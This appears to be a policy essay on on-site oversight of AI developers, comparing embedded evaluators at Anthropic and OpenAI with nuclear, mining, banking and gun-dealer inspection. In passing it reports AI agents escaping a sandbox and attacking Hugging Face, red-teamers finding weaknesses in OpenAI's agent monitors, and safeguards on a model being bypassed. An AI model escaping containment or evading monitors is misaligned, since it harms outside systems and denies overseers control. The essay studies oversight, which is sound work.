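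METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards the results it scores highly. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It also expects to test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Earlier testing suggests this will be useful. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking those systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's October summary.

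Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Its staff will help monitor and debug training and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The fourth organization, the nonprofit Transluce, has published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce staff spending six weeks on site from early December to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish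 a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. If Transluce found that the tests had failed to detect deception in an unreleased model, the public version of the report would not include that finding. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, so it can appeal to someone other than the managers it is assessing.

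### Inspectors and evaluators compared

The table compares the NRC's arrangement with those at the two companies.

| | NRC residents | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | Federal rules and the plant's license | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Who chooses them | NRC | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four, and must approve Transluce's staff |
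| Who pays | NRC, partly from fees it charges plant owners | METR's donors, with workspace and equipment from Anthropic | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI |
| Scope | Anything related to the license | Employee-like access | Selected models, records and questions |
| Publication | Quarterly reports; NRC rules on claims of secrecy | No veto; Anthropic can redact | Redactions possible; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
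| Power to compel | NRC can fine the owner, go to court or suspend the license | None | None |
| What ends the access | Residents rotate, but the NRC stays | Anthropic's decision or the end of the agreement | For example, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

Embedded evaluators may be able to do nearly as much in their daily work as resident inspectors. METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools and talk to staff, and its members know more about frontier models than most people a government could hire. But evaluators have less power when a company refuses them access. A nuclear plant owner who kept a resident inspector out of the control room would risk losing the license. If Anthropic refused METR a document, METR could only complain in public or leave.

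Public complaint can put some pressure on a company. A company that had promised openness and then expelled its evaluators would look as if it had something to hide, especially just before a share sale. State law might also help. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that committed to embedded evaluators in its published safety framework would be legally required to admit them. But it could later amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

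Bank examiners can see almost anything and order a bank to change its practices, but they keep most of their findings secret, and a bank is not even allowed to reveal the rating they give it. METR and Apollo can publish their conclusions but cannot order anyone to act on them. NRC resident inspectors come closest to being able both to inform the public and to order changes.

NRC residents use their own agency's communication equipment in a private office, while METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment, so the company could in principle see what they open and write. A worried employee might hesitate to contact them that way. Evaluators could keep a private phone line and a room outside the company's network for these conversations, without taking any model weights or code out of the building.

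### The critics and the case for secrecy

A few days after Amodei's first essay, the blogger SE Gyges rejected the idea of relying on METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end any authority METR has there whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

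The point about authority is correct, and nothing Anthropic has announced since then changes it. The point about staffing is weaker for a single study, since two and a half people were enough to find that the public risk report was misleading on an important question, though they could not watch a whole company. The November findings are some evidence that METR is independent, because an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish them just before a share sale. But one study can't show what METR would do if it found something that might stop a major release.

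Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements and thinks the company chose credible partners. But he criticizes OpenAI because, he argues, the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce's description of its own access supports him. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so it should soon be clear whether his suspicion is right.

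Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement with OpenAI, conceded that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some of what evaluators see could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish reasoned conclusions without releasing it. The case for secrecy is especially strong for the November study. If Anthropic has found ways to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. Evaluators can also create security risks. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access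 to public models, and in a separate incident attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic decides which passages to remove, and readers may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects safety or the share price. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, the NRC decides which of the owner's documents stay secret. AI companies could let a third party, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, read the full report and rule on each redaction, without publishing anything more. A government agency could do the same if Congress gave it the job.

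### Growing close to the company

Permanent inspectors learn things that visitors miss, but they may also grow too friendly with the company they inspect. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a large hole in the lid of its reactor. The case shows that daily presence doesn't guarantee that inspectors will catch serious damage, though it doesn't prove that these inspectors had grown too friendly with the owner.

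Banking offers more direct evidence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. One interviewee reported seeing this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job.

If that can happen in three weeks, the NRC's seven-year limit will not prevent it. In AI the limit would have no effect for now, since Anthropic is only about six years old. A limit of a year or two would fit the industry better, but new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and there are few people to rotate in. An evaluation group could move its staff between companies, so that they kept their skills but lost their attachment to any one office. The companies would probably object that the evaluators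 were carrying secrets to a competitor.

AI evaluators and the companies' safety researchers are also unusually close. They often know one another, attend the same events and apply for the same jobs, so a rule against socializing that works around a rural power plant would be hard to enforce in San Francisco or Berkeley. Rules about money are easier to enforce. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold its shares. Neither rule covers an evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year. A waiting period before evaluators could take such a job would deal with that, but some good candidates would then refuse to become evaluators.

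METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It relies on donations, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But an evaluator also needs access, because without it there is nothing to study and less to show donors. METR took no fee for the November report, but it needed Anthropic's permission to write it and will want permission for the next one. That could lead even an honest evaluator to soften its wording.

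Having several evaluators helps a little. METR and Apollo will both look at how OpenAI's models behave in training, so if one missed something obvious, the other's findings might embarrass it. A better remedy would be to give evaluators a legal right to come back regardless of what they had written. The legislation Amodei proposes could do this if it did not let each company pick its evaluator and replace it at will.

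### Public supervisors

The government could also employ the on-site inspectors itself. The legal scholar Peter Wills has argued for public supervisors of AI companies. Their right of access would come from a statute, so a company could not shorten their stay or replace them with someone more agreeable. They could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and compare it with what they had seen at OpenAI. Companies might be more willing to share trade secrets with them because federal employees who leak such secrets face criminal penalties. The supervisors could also report serious problems to officials who can act on them.

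The NRC hires some resident inspectors with little experience and can train them because it has plants, simulators and 50 years of practice. A new AI agency would have nothing equivalent at first. It might have to borrow staff from METR or Apollo, who would bring their social ties as well as their skills.

A government body would not necessarily be more independent, either. Its supervisors would be independent of the company but not of the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, years before his term ended. The government's current AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. An administration that wants companies to police themselves could tell its supervisors to inspect less thoroughly, or use them to pressure a company it disliked.

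Pressure can come from inside an agency too. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pushed her to change a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The public heard about the dispute only because she sued and released recordings she had secretly made at work. If her findings had gone into a quarterly report, as an NRC resident's do, they would have been harder to soften quietly.

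Congress could guard against this by requiring supervisors to publish regular reports and by giving their leaders fixed terms, although Hanson's dismissal suggests that fixed terms offer limited protection. It could also keep private evaluators on site alongside the government supervisors. A nonprofit with a statutory right to enter and publish would answer to neither the company nor the White House, and could report what the supervisors missed.

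## Standards, findings and penalties

Unlike METR, which can only tell Anthropic about a problem, a federal inspector can make a business fix one, but only if the business has broken a written rule. The rules for reactors, mines and gun shops are mostly precise enough that inspectors and businesses agree on whether one was broken. They argue about how serious the violation was and what should be done about it.

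### A broken valve at a reactor

In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were shutting down a reactor when a valve in one of its cooling systems failed to open. The plant would have needed that valve to keep the core cool in some emergencies. The NRC concluded that the valve had been broken for more than a year without the owner's tests revealing it.

The agency grades most safety findings by how much the problem raised the yearly chance of serious damage to the reactor core. It uses other scales for security and emergency planning.

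| Color | Added yearly chance of core damage | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The owner fixes the problem; no extra inspection |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check whether the owner found the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A team looks for wider weaknesses behind the problem |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team examines how the whole plant is run |

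Suppose a plant normally has a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, which rises to 8 in 100,000 while a certain pump is broken. If the pump stays broken for a month, the added risk is a twelfth of 6 in 100,000, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If nobody notices for six months, the added risk is 3 in 100,000 and the finding is yellow.

The NRC issued a red finding for the Browns Ferry valve in 2011 and kept the reactor under closer oversight until 2014. Red findings are very rare, and nearly all of the few hundred findings inspectors write up each year are green.

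The NRC seldom fines an owner for a graded finding. It reserves fines mainly for deliberate violations, for misleading inspectors, and for cases with serious actual consequences. But the owner pays for the extra inspection, at more than $300 an hour.

The NRC's estimates use decades of data about how often pumps and valves fail, and detailed models of how one failure leads to another. Nobody could calculate a color for an AI company this way, so an AI inspectorate would have to grade its findings by judgment, which is closer to how MSHA works.

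### Too much methane in a mine

An inspector measures 1.2% methane where a machine is cutting coal. The machine should have stopped at 1%, so the inspector writes a citation naming the standard and sets a deadline for correcting the violation.

The inspector then decides whether the violation was "significant and substantial", which MSHA's *Mine Inspections* defines as reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness. At 1.2% the gas can't explode yet, so besides the meter reading the inspector has to consider whether gas was building up, how well the air was moving and what could have made a spark. The inspector also judges how careless the operator was. These judgments help determine the fine, which can reach about $90,000 for an ordinary violation and $330,000 for a flagrant one.

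In recent years MSHA has issued roughly 80,000 to 100,000 citations and orders a year and has classified about a fifth to a quarter of the violations as "significant and substantial." An operator who disagrees has 10 days to request a meeting with the district office and can also contest the citation before the independent review commission.

Withdrawal orders are the stronger tool. An inspector can issue one when there is an imminent danger or when the operator has missed the deadline for fixing a violation, has not trained its miners properly, or has repeatedly shown what the law calls an unwarrantable failure to comply.

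### Bad records at a gun dealer

In 2017 ATF found 11 violations at PF Custom Guns, a gunsmith in Asheville, North Carolina, including missing records and guns with their serial numbers removed. It held a warning conference, where the owner promised to take an inventory every year. When investigators came back in 2021, he had not done so and could not account for several guns. They found nine violations, five of them repeats, and ATF revoked the license. Smoking Gun, an advocacy website critical of the gun industry, describes the case in *Trump DOJ Ends Policy That Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*.

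The first inspection mattered because ATF can revoke a license only for a willful violation. A missing signature on a sales form breaks the rules whatever the reason for it, but to revoke the license, ATF generally has to prove that the dealer knew the rule and ignored it or did not care. A record of an earlier warning is good evidence of that.

Most inspections end much more mildly. Smoking Gun reports that ATF made 8,689 compliance inspections in fiscal 2023 and found violations in nearly half. It sent 667 warning letters and held 166 warning conferences. It revoked 173 licenses that year, according to The Trace (2024), a news organization that covers guns. Most of the other dealers with violations received only a report listing the violations.

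A dealer who receives a notice of revocation can ask ATF for a hearing and then take the case to a federal district court, which considers it afresh.

### ATF's changes of policy on revocation

Between late 2010 and mid-2021 ATF revoked an average of 4.5 licenses a month. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced a "zero tolerance" policy, under which ATF would revoke the license of any dealer who willfully committed one of five violations: selling to someone barred from having guns, skipping a background check, falsifying records, ignoring a trace request or refusing an inspection. Just Security reports that ATF kept an exception for extraordinary circumstances, such as a small dealer deceived by a criminal employee.

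Revocations rose to 88 in 2022, according to The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy*, and to 195 in fiscal 2024, still only about 2% of that year's 9,696 inspections. From July 2021 through 2024, ATF found one of the five violations at 1,087 licensees, and 41% of them kept their licenses.

The gun lobby argued that the policy punished paperwork errors. NRA-ILA (2025), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, pointed out that the form for each sale has nearly 100 entries, so a shop selling a few thousand guns a year has hundreds of thousands of chances to make a mistake. Smoking Gun replied that about two-thirds of the revoked dealers whose inspection reports ATF published had broken the same rules before. Both claims can be true, since a busy shop can repeat the same clerical mistake year after year.

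ATF softened the policy in August 2024, while a dealer was suing over it, and repealed it on April 7, 2025. Under its replacement, ATF's *Federal Firearms Administrative Action Policy and Procedures* (2025), investigators no longer start from a presumption of revocation. They weigh the dealer's intent and history, any danger to the public, and whether the dealer reported the problem voluntarily. In 2026 ATF also proposed a rule abandoning its earlier position that an unintentional violation could count as willful.

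According to ProPublica figures quoted by Smoking Gun, the number of dealers losing their licenses fell 69%, from 183 in 2024 to 56 in 2025. The 2025 number is almost exactly the yearly average before zero tolerance. Some dealers have also returned to the trade. ATF revoked an Arizona shop's license in 2023 after four inspections in five years, and a federal judge upheld the decision. In July 2025, however, the agency licensed another business belonging to one of the shop's owners.

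A dealer's duty to run background checks and keep records hardly changed in those years, yet the number of revocations more than tripled and then fell back. This is partly because ATF can't fine dealers for most record-keeping violations, so it has few options between issuing a warning and closing the business. An AI law would need intermediate penalties to avoid similar swings in enforcement.

An AI inspection system would also have to avoid punishing developers for honesty. The NRC tries to do this by treating problems that plants record themselves more leniently. A North Carolina gun dealer lost his license in 2023 for selling a handgun to an 18-year-old, a violation he says he reported himself.

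### What an AI inspector would check against

No agreed standard defines when a frontier model is safe enough. An inspector could use the developer's own framework, a technical standard written by someone else, or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

California already requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers choose the wording. An inspector can check the logs to see whether a company kept a promise that a person will review every alert about its AI agents within an hour, but can hardly show that a competitor broke a promise of "appropriate oversight". A law that punishes developers only for breaking their promises therefore encourages them to make vague ones. Even a fairly specific threshold can be hard to apply, as METR found when it concluded that Anthropic's models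 might already have crossed one.

Mine operators write some of their own rules too. Each underground coal mine has a plan for ventilation and another for supporting the roof, suited to its own rock and gas. But MSHA must approve the plans, and inspectors then enforce them like any other standard. Such a plan required the roof supports that were missing at Upper Big Branch. California has no step at which an official can reject an AI developer's framework for being weak.

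With a technical standard, every company would face the same rule, but existing standards do little to provide one. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Neither gives a test score above which a model is too dangerous to run.

The 1% limit for methane works because the gas becomes explosive at a fixed concentration, about five times the limit. There is no known score on a hacking test at which an AI model becomes dangerous. How much harm the model could do depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it. Models also improve so quickly that a limit chosen this year could be useless next year.

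In a June 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, neither side could point to a written rule on how hard a model's safeguards must be to defeat. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same test to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is the company's own account.

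Legislators could write some technical standards now, such as how long developers must keep logs, who may access the weights, and how quickly someone must act on an alert. Inspectors could check compliance with these standards without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, but a company could meet all of them and still train a dangerous model.

A safety case deals with that question directly. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In a safety case for an AI model used internally, a company might argue that the model can't do serious damage with the access it has, or that monitors would catch it if it tried. The claims Apollo is testing at OpenAI could form part of such a case.

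The developer writes its own safety case, the argument that its system is safe, and has an interest in reaching that conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe. An inspector who lacks the expertise to challenge a clever argument may end up checking only that the document exists. Two competent inspectors might also disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, which makes it a poor basis for a fine.

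Nuclear regulation turns a plant's safety argument into specific limits that inspectors can check. Before the NRC licenses a reactor, the company submits an analysis of how the plant would survive various accidents. If that analysis assumes that a pump delivers a certain flow, the license requires at least that flow, and an inspector watching a pump test doesn't have to reconsider the whole analysis. A regulator could similarly require a developer whose safety case relied on monitoring to keep its monitors running on every agent and catch a set share of planted misbehavior. Experts would review the safety case at the start and after major changes, while ordinary inspectors enforced the limits. This would require an agency with the power to reject a bad safety case, which no American AI law has created.

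### A withdrawal order for AI

The Mine Act defines imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. An inspector who finds such a danger immediately orders everyone out of the affected area except those needed to fix the problem. The written order must describe the danger and the area in detail. The operator can appeal to the review commission, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The commission's judges make allowance for how quickly the inspector had to decide, and generally ask whether the decision was an abuse of discretion.

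A withdrawal order at a mine protects people by moving them away from the danger. Most of the people an AI model might harm are outside the developer's facilities, so the order would have to withdraw the model from the systems it could damage. For internal deployment, that might mean cutting the model's internet connection or canceling its passwords while leaving it available for study. For a training run, it would mean saving a checkpoint and pausing. As in a mine, the staff who monitor and repair the system would have to keep working.

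The clearest imminent danger would be AI agents that had escaped their sandbox and were attacking other computers, as happened to Hugging Face. Someone copying the weights out of the building would also qualify, and so might a company leaving agents running with access to important systems when it knew its monitors had failed. A worrying test result from a model with no outside access probably would not qualify, because there would be time to investigate.

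Training is a harder case than internal use. If the developer lets a model practice with real tools during training, the model can act, and the danger may be immediate. More often the concern is what the finished model could do. Pausing the run would delay that model, but the developer could still use a checkpoint it has already saved, so the order might need to cover checkpoints too.

The other grounds for withdrawing miners may be more useful. An inspector who learned about the message board at OpenAI in May could have cited the company for a gap in its sandboxes and set a deadline for fixing it. If the company missed the deadline, the inspector could have ordered the agents stopped without having to prove that an attack was imminent, which would have been difficult.

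A mistaken halt to training is expensive, but the run can continue from its last checkpoint. At the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day for 50,000 accelerators, a 72-hour halt costs $7.2 million. If the halt would prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.72%. This calculation leaves out what the company loses by falling behind competitors. Even if that loss were ten times the cost of the idle chips, the break-even chance would be only about 8%.

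Stopping a model that customers already use costs much more. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people before the June order. It could not separate foreign users from the rest in time, so it shut both models down for everyone. About two weeks later, the government let selected cybersecurity teams use Mythos 5 again (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. A product earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so a halt that long would cost almost $1 billion.

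With costs like these, review has to be quick. It also has to be more thorough than in a mine, where an inspector can point to a meter reading, because AI evidence can take weeks to interpret. A sensible rule might let two inspectors jointly order a halt of up to 72 hours, which a senior official and outside experts would review within the first 24. To extend the halt, the government would need a judge's approval, in a closed hearing if the evidence included trade secrets.

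### Anthropic's leaked bill

By contrast, Anthropic's draft federal bill would have the government go to court first. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model's release or use if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

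The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics noticed that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model running.

| | Mine withdrawal order | Leaked bill | June 2026 order |
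|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The inspector | A federal judge | The government |
| Harm required | Death or serious harm to one person | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A national security concern |
| Reasons | Written description of the danger | Detailed case in court | No specific details, according to Anthropic |
| When it takes effect | At once | When the judge rules | The same day |
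| Who must go to a judge | The operator, to lift it | Commerce, to obtain it | The company, to challenge it |

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June it had supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts, and the order it had just received did not appear to come from anything like that process. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft by comparing it with how courts handle urgent workplace hazards. He agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

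The comparison with workplace law is accurate. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the workplace and has to ask a federal court, which can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer. But that law covers ordinary workplaces, and Congress gave mine inspectors a stronger power because mining is unusually dangerous. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that frontier AI needs the stricter approach because some accidents could do permanent harm, so the government should stop the model before arguing the case.

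He is probably right about emergencies that unfold in hours. The draft gives evaluators up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and Commerce would start preparing its case only after that report. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over by then. Going to court first is much more reasonable for a planned release, where the government may have weeks to examine the model.

The draft would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Anthropic has said it will revise the parts of its bill that override state law, and Cimino said the other criticisms were open to discussion. If the ban on standards stayed in the bill, a judge deciding whether to block a model would have no standard like the methane limit to apply, and would have to choose between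 the government's experts and the company's.

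## Evidence that inspection reduces harm

The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces in California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some of the businesses it inspected. The evidence on mines and gun dealers is weaker and more mixed. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that nobody can count how many of them inspections prevent.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

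Inspectors often go where there have been accidents or complaints. A simple comparison of injury rates at inspected and uninspected businesses would therefore make the inspected ones look more dangerous, even if the inspections helped.

Comparing each business before and after its inspection can overstate how much inspections help. Suppose a group of workshops each average five injuries a year, with the number varying by chance. If inspectors visit only the workshops that just had eight or more, those workshops will probably have about five the next year. The agency could then claim credit for a drop of more than a third that would have happened anyway.

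Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, also told Congress that recorded injuries can rise while a workplace gets safer, because inspectors often find that a company's injury log is incomplete and make it keep a better one. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled.

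### Inspections at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) treated this as close to a randomized trial. They matched 409 inspected single-site firms with at least ten employees to uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection gives a company no new reason to record those differently.

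Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% at the inspected firms, relative to the others. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over that time.

The researchers found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs. The 95% confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The interval for sales was much wider, from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the researchers could have missed a moderate loss of business.

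A Department of Labor review rated the evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA selected firms for inspection, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. Some of those might have been firms that the agency had selected but not inspected. However, the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, so a large bias is unlikely.

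The same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later studied a federal OSHA program that also assigned some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a drop of 9%. Without an inspection, a typical workplace in the study would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

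OSHA and its state partners can visit less than 1% of about 8 million workplaces a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), so it matters which ones they choose. Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Simply choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

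Researchers could work this out only because OSHA had inspected some workplaces at random. Predictions also depend on honest data. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that an agency that chooses inspections by reported injury rates will visit many compliant firms and miss dangerous ones that under-report. An AI inspectorate that relied on reported incidents would likewise tend to visit the developers that looked hardest for incidents.

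### Mines

Kniesner and Leeth were much more skeptical about MSHA in *Data Mining Mining Data* (2003). They ran more than 200 regressions on quarterly data for underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 to estimate how injuries changed with enforcement, after allowing for other factors such as hours worked. Only one showed a clear fall in injuries when enforcement increased.

The researchers never found a benefit when they related a mine's injuries to enforcement at that same mine. They attributed this to injuries bringing in more inspectors. So they also related a mine's injuries to enforcement at the other mines in its district, which might frighten the mine's managers into being careful but would not depend on the mine's own accidents. This approach produced their only favorable result.

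Kniesner and Leeth used that result to estimate that MSHA would need 3,584 extra inspections to prevent one injury. The inspections would cost at least $463,966, about 2.1 times what they thought preventing the injury was worth. They argued that miners would gain more if a quarter of MSHA's enforcement budget were spent on things like heart disease screening instead.

However, the calculation appears to contain a mistake. The regression estimated injuries at each mine, but the calculation uses the result as the total for the whole industry. There were 572 mines, so 3,584 extra inspections would prevent one injury at each, or 572 in all, which is about six inspections per injury prevented.

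The paper covers 252,411 inspections and about 92,200 injuries, and its favorable regression implies that 1% more enforcement would reduce injuries by about 0.4%. Roughly 2,500 extra inspections would therefore prevent about 380 injuries, or about one for every seven inspections. At the paper's minimum cost of about $130 per inspection, preventing an injury would cost less than $1,000. Kniesner and Leeth still concluded in the journal version (2004) that MSHA was not cost-effective.

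Kniesner and Leeth deliberately picked the result most favorable to MSHA, so it doesn't prove that extra inspections are worth their cost. More importantly, their other regressions showed no clear benefit. But they were testing whether more enforcement helped at mines that already had four or five safety inspections a quarter, while most workplaces under OSHA go years without one. The first inspection in years could do a lot of good even if a sixth in three months adds little.

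The study also provides little evidence about disasters. It left out inspections of mine ventilation, which it classed as health inspections, although poor airflow contributed to the explosion at Upper Big Branch. Only 428 of the injuries were fatal, and the cost calculation assumed that inspections would reduce deaths and lesser injuries in the same proportion. These data would hardly show whether inspectors are better at preventing explosions than minor injuries.

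### Gun dealers

The most quoted number on gun dealers comes from a 2009 study by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli. Everytown's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower* cites the study for the claim that trafficking within a state was 64% lower in places with strong regulation and oversight of dealers. The researchers compared 54 cities, using traces of crime guns, state laws, and a survey of what local police did to make dealers follow the law.

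Cities with strict oversight probably differ from other cities in many ways. Adjusting for local gun ownership eliminated the apparent benefit of one type of law, which lets officials refuse someone a permit to buy a gun. The link with dealer oversight was stronger, but that oversight was a mixture of state laws and local policing, so the link doesn't show what ATF's own inspections achieve.

*Licensed firearm dealers, ATF inspection violations, and the impact on local shootings* (Stansfield, Semenza and colleagues, 2025) compared neighborhood shootings before and after ATF inspections of gun dealers that found violations between 2015 and 2017. The inspections had a limited effect on shootings overall, though shootings gradually declined in economically disadvantaged areas. This is weak evidence in either direction, because ATF does not choose dealers at random and a gun sold in one neighborhood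 may be fired years later in another city.

A measure more closely tied to dealers' sales would be more sensitive to the effect of inspections. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) compared Chicago, Detroit and Gary, where the stings took place, with other cities by counting the crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. ATF could use its trace data to study inspections in the same way, especially if it assigned some inspections at random.

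### Reactors

Researchers cannot study reactor accidents this way because they are too rare. The plant in the earlier example had a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year. If all 95 reactors had that risk, there would be one such accident about every 530 years on average. If cutting inspections doubled the risk, the chance of no accident in the next 20 years would be 93%, compared with 96% if the risk had stayed the same. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the cuts had been safe.

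The NRC instead counts things that happen more often, such as emergency shutdowns, equipment failures and inspection findings. It also estimates how close each serious event came to damaging the core. These measures can show whether a plant is getting better or worse, but only if someone notices the problem and recognizes what it could lead to. People at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio saw the problem but didn't realize it was dangerous.

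### The hole at Davis-Besse

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor's lid. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out, turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can corrode the steel.

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. Acid had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held it in place, leaving a hole of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, was holding back the high-pressure water in the reactor. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing the water that cooled its core.

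The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, the plant for failing to give safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew about the plant.

The NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 and decided that plants would find a leaking nozzle long before the acid did serious damage. But tests showed that acid from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to detect could remove about four inches of steel a year. Some people at the NRC knew of these results, but most of the staff did not.

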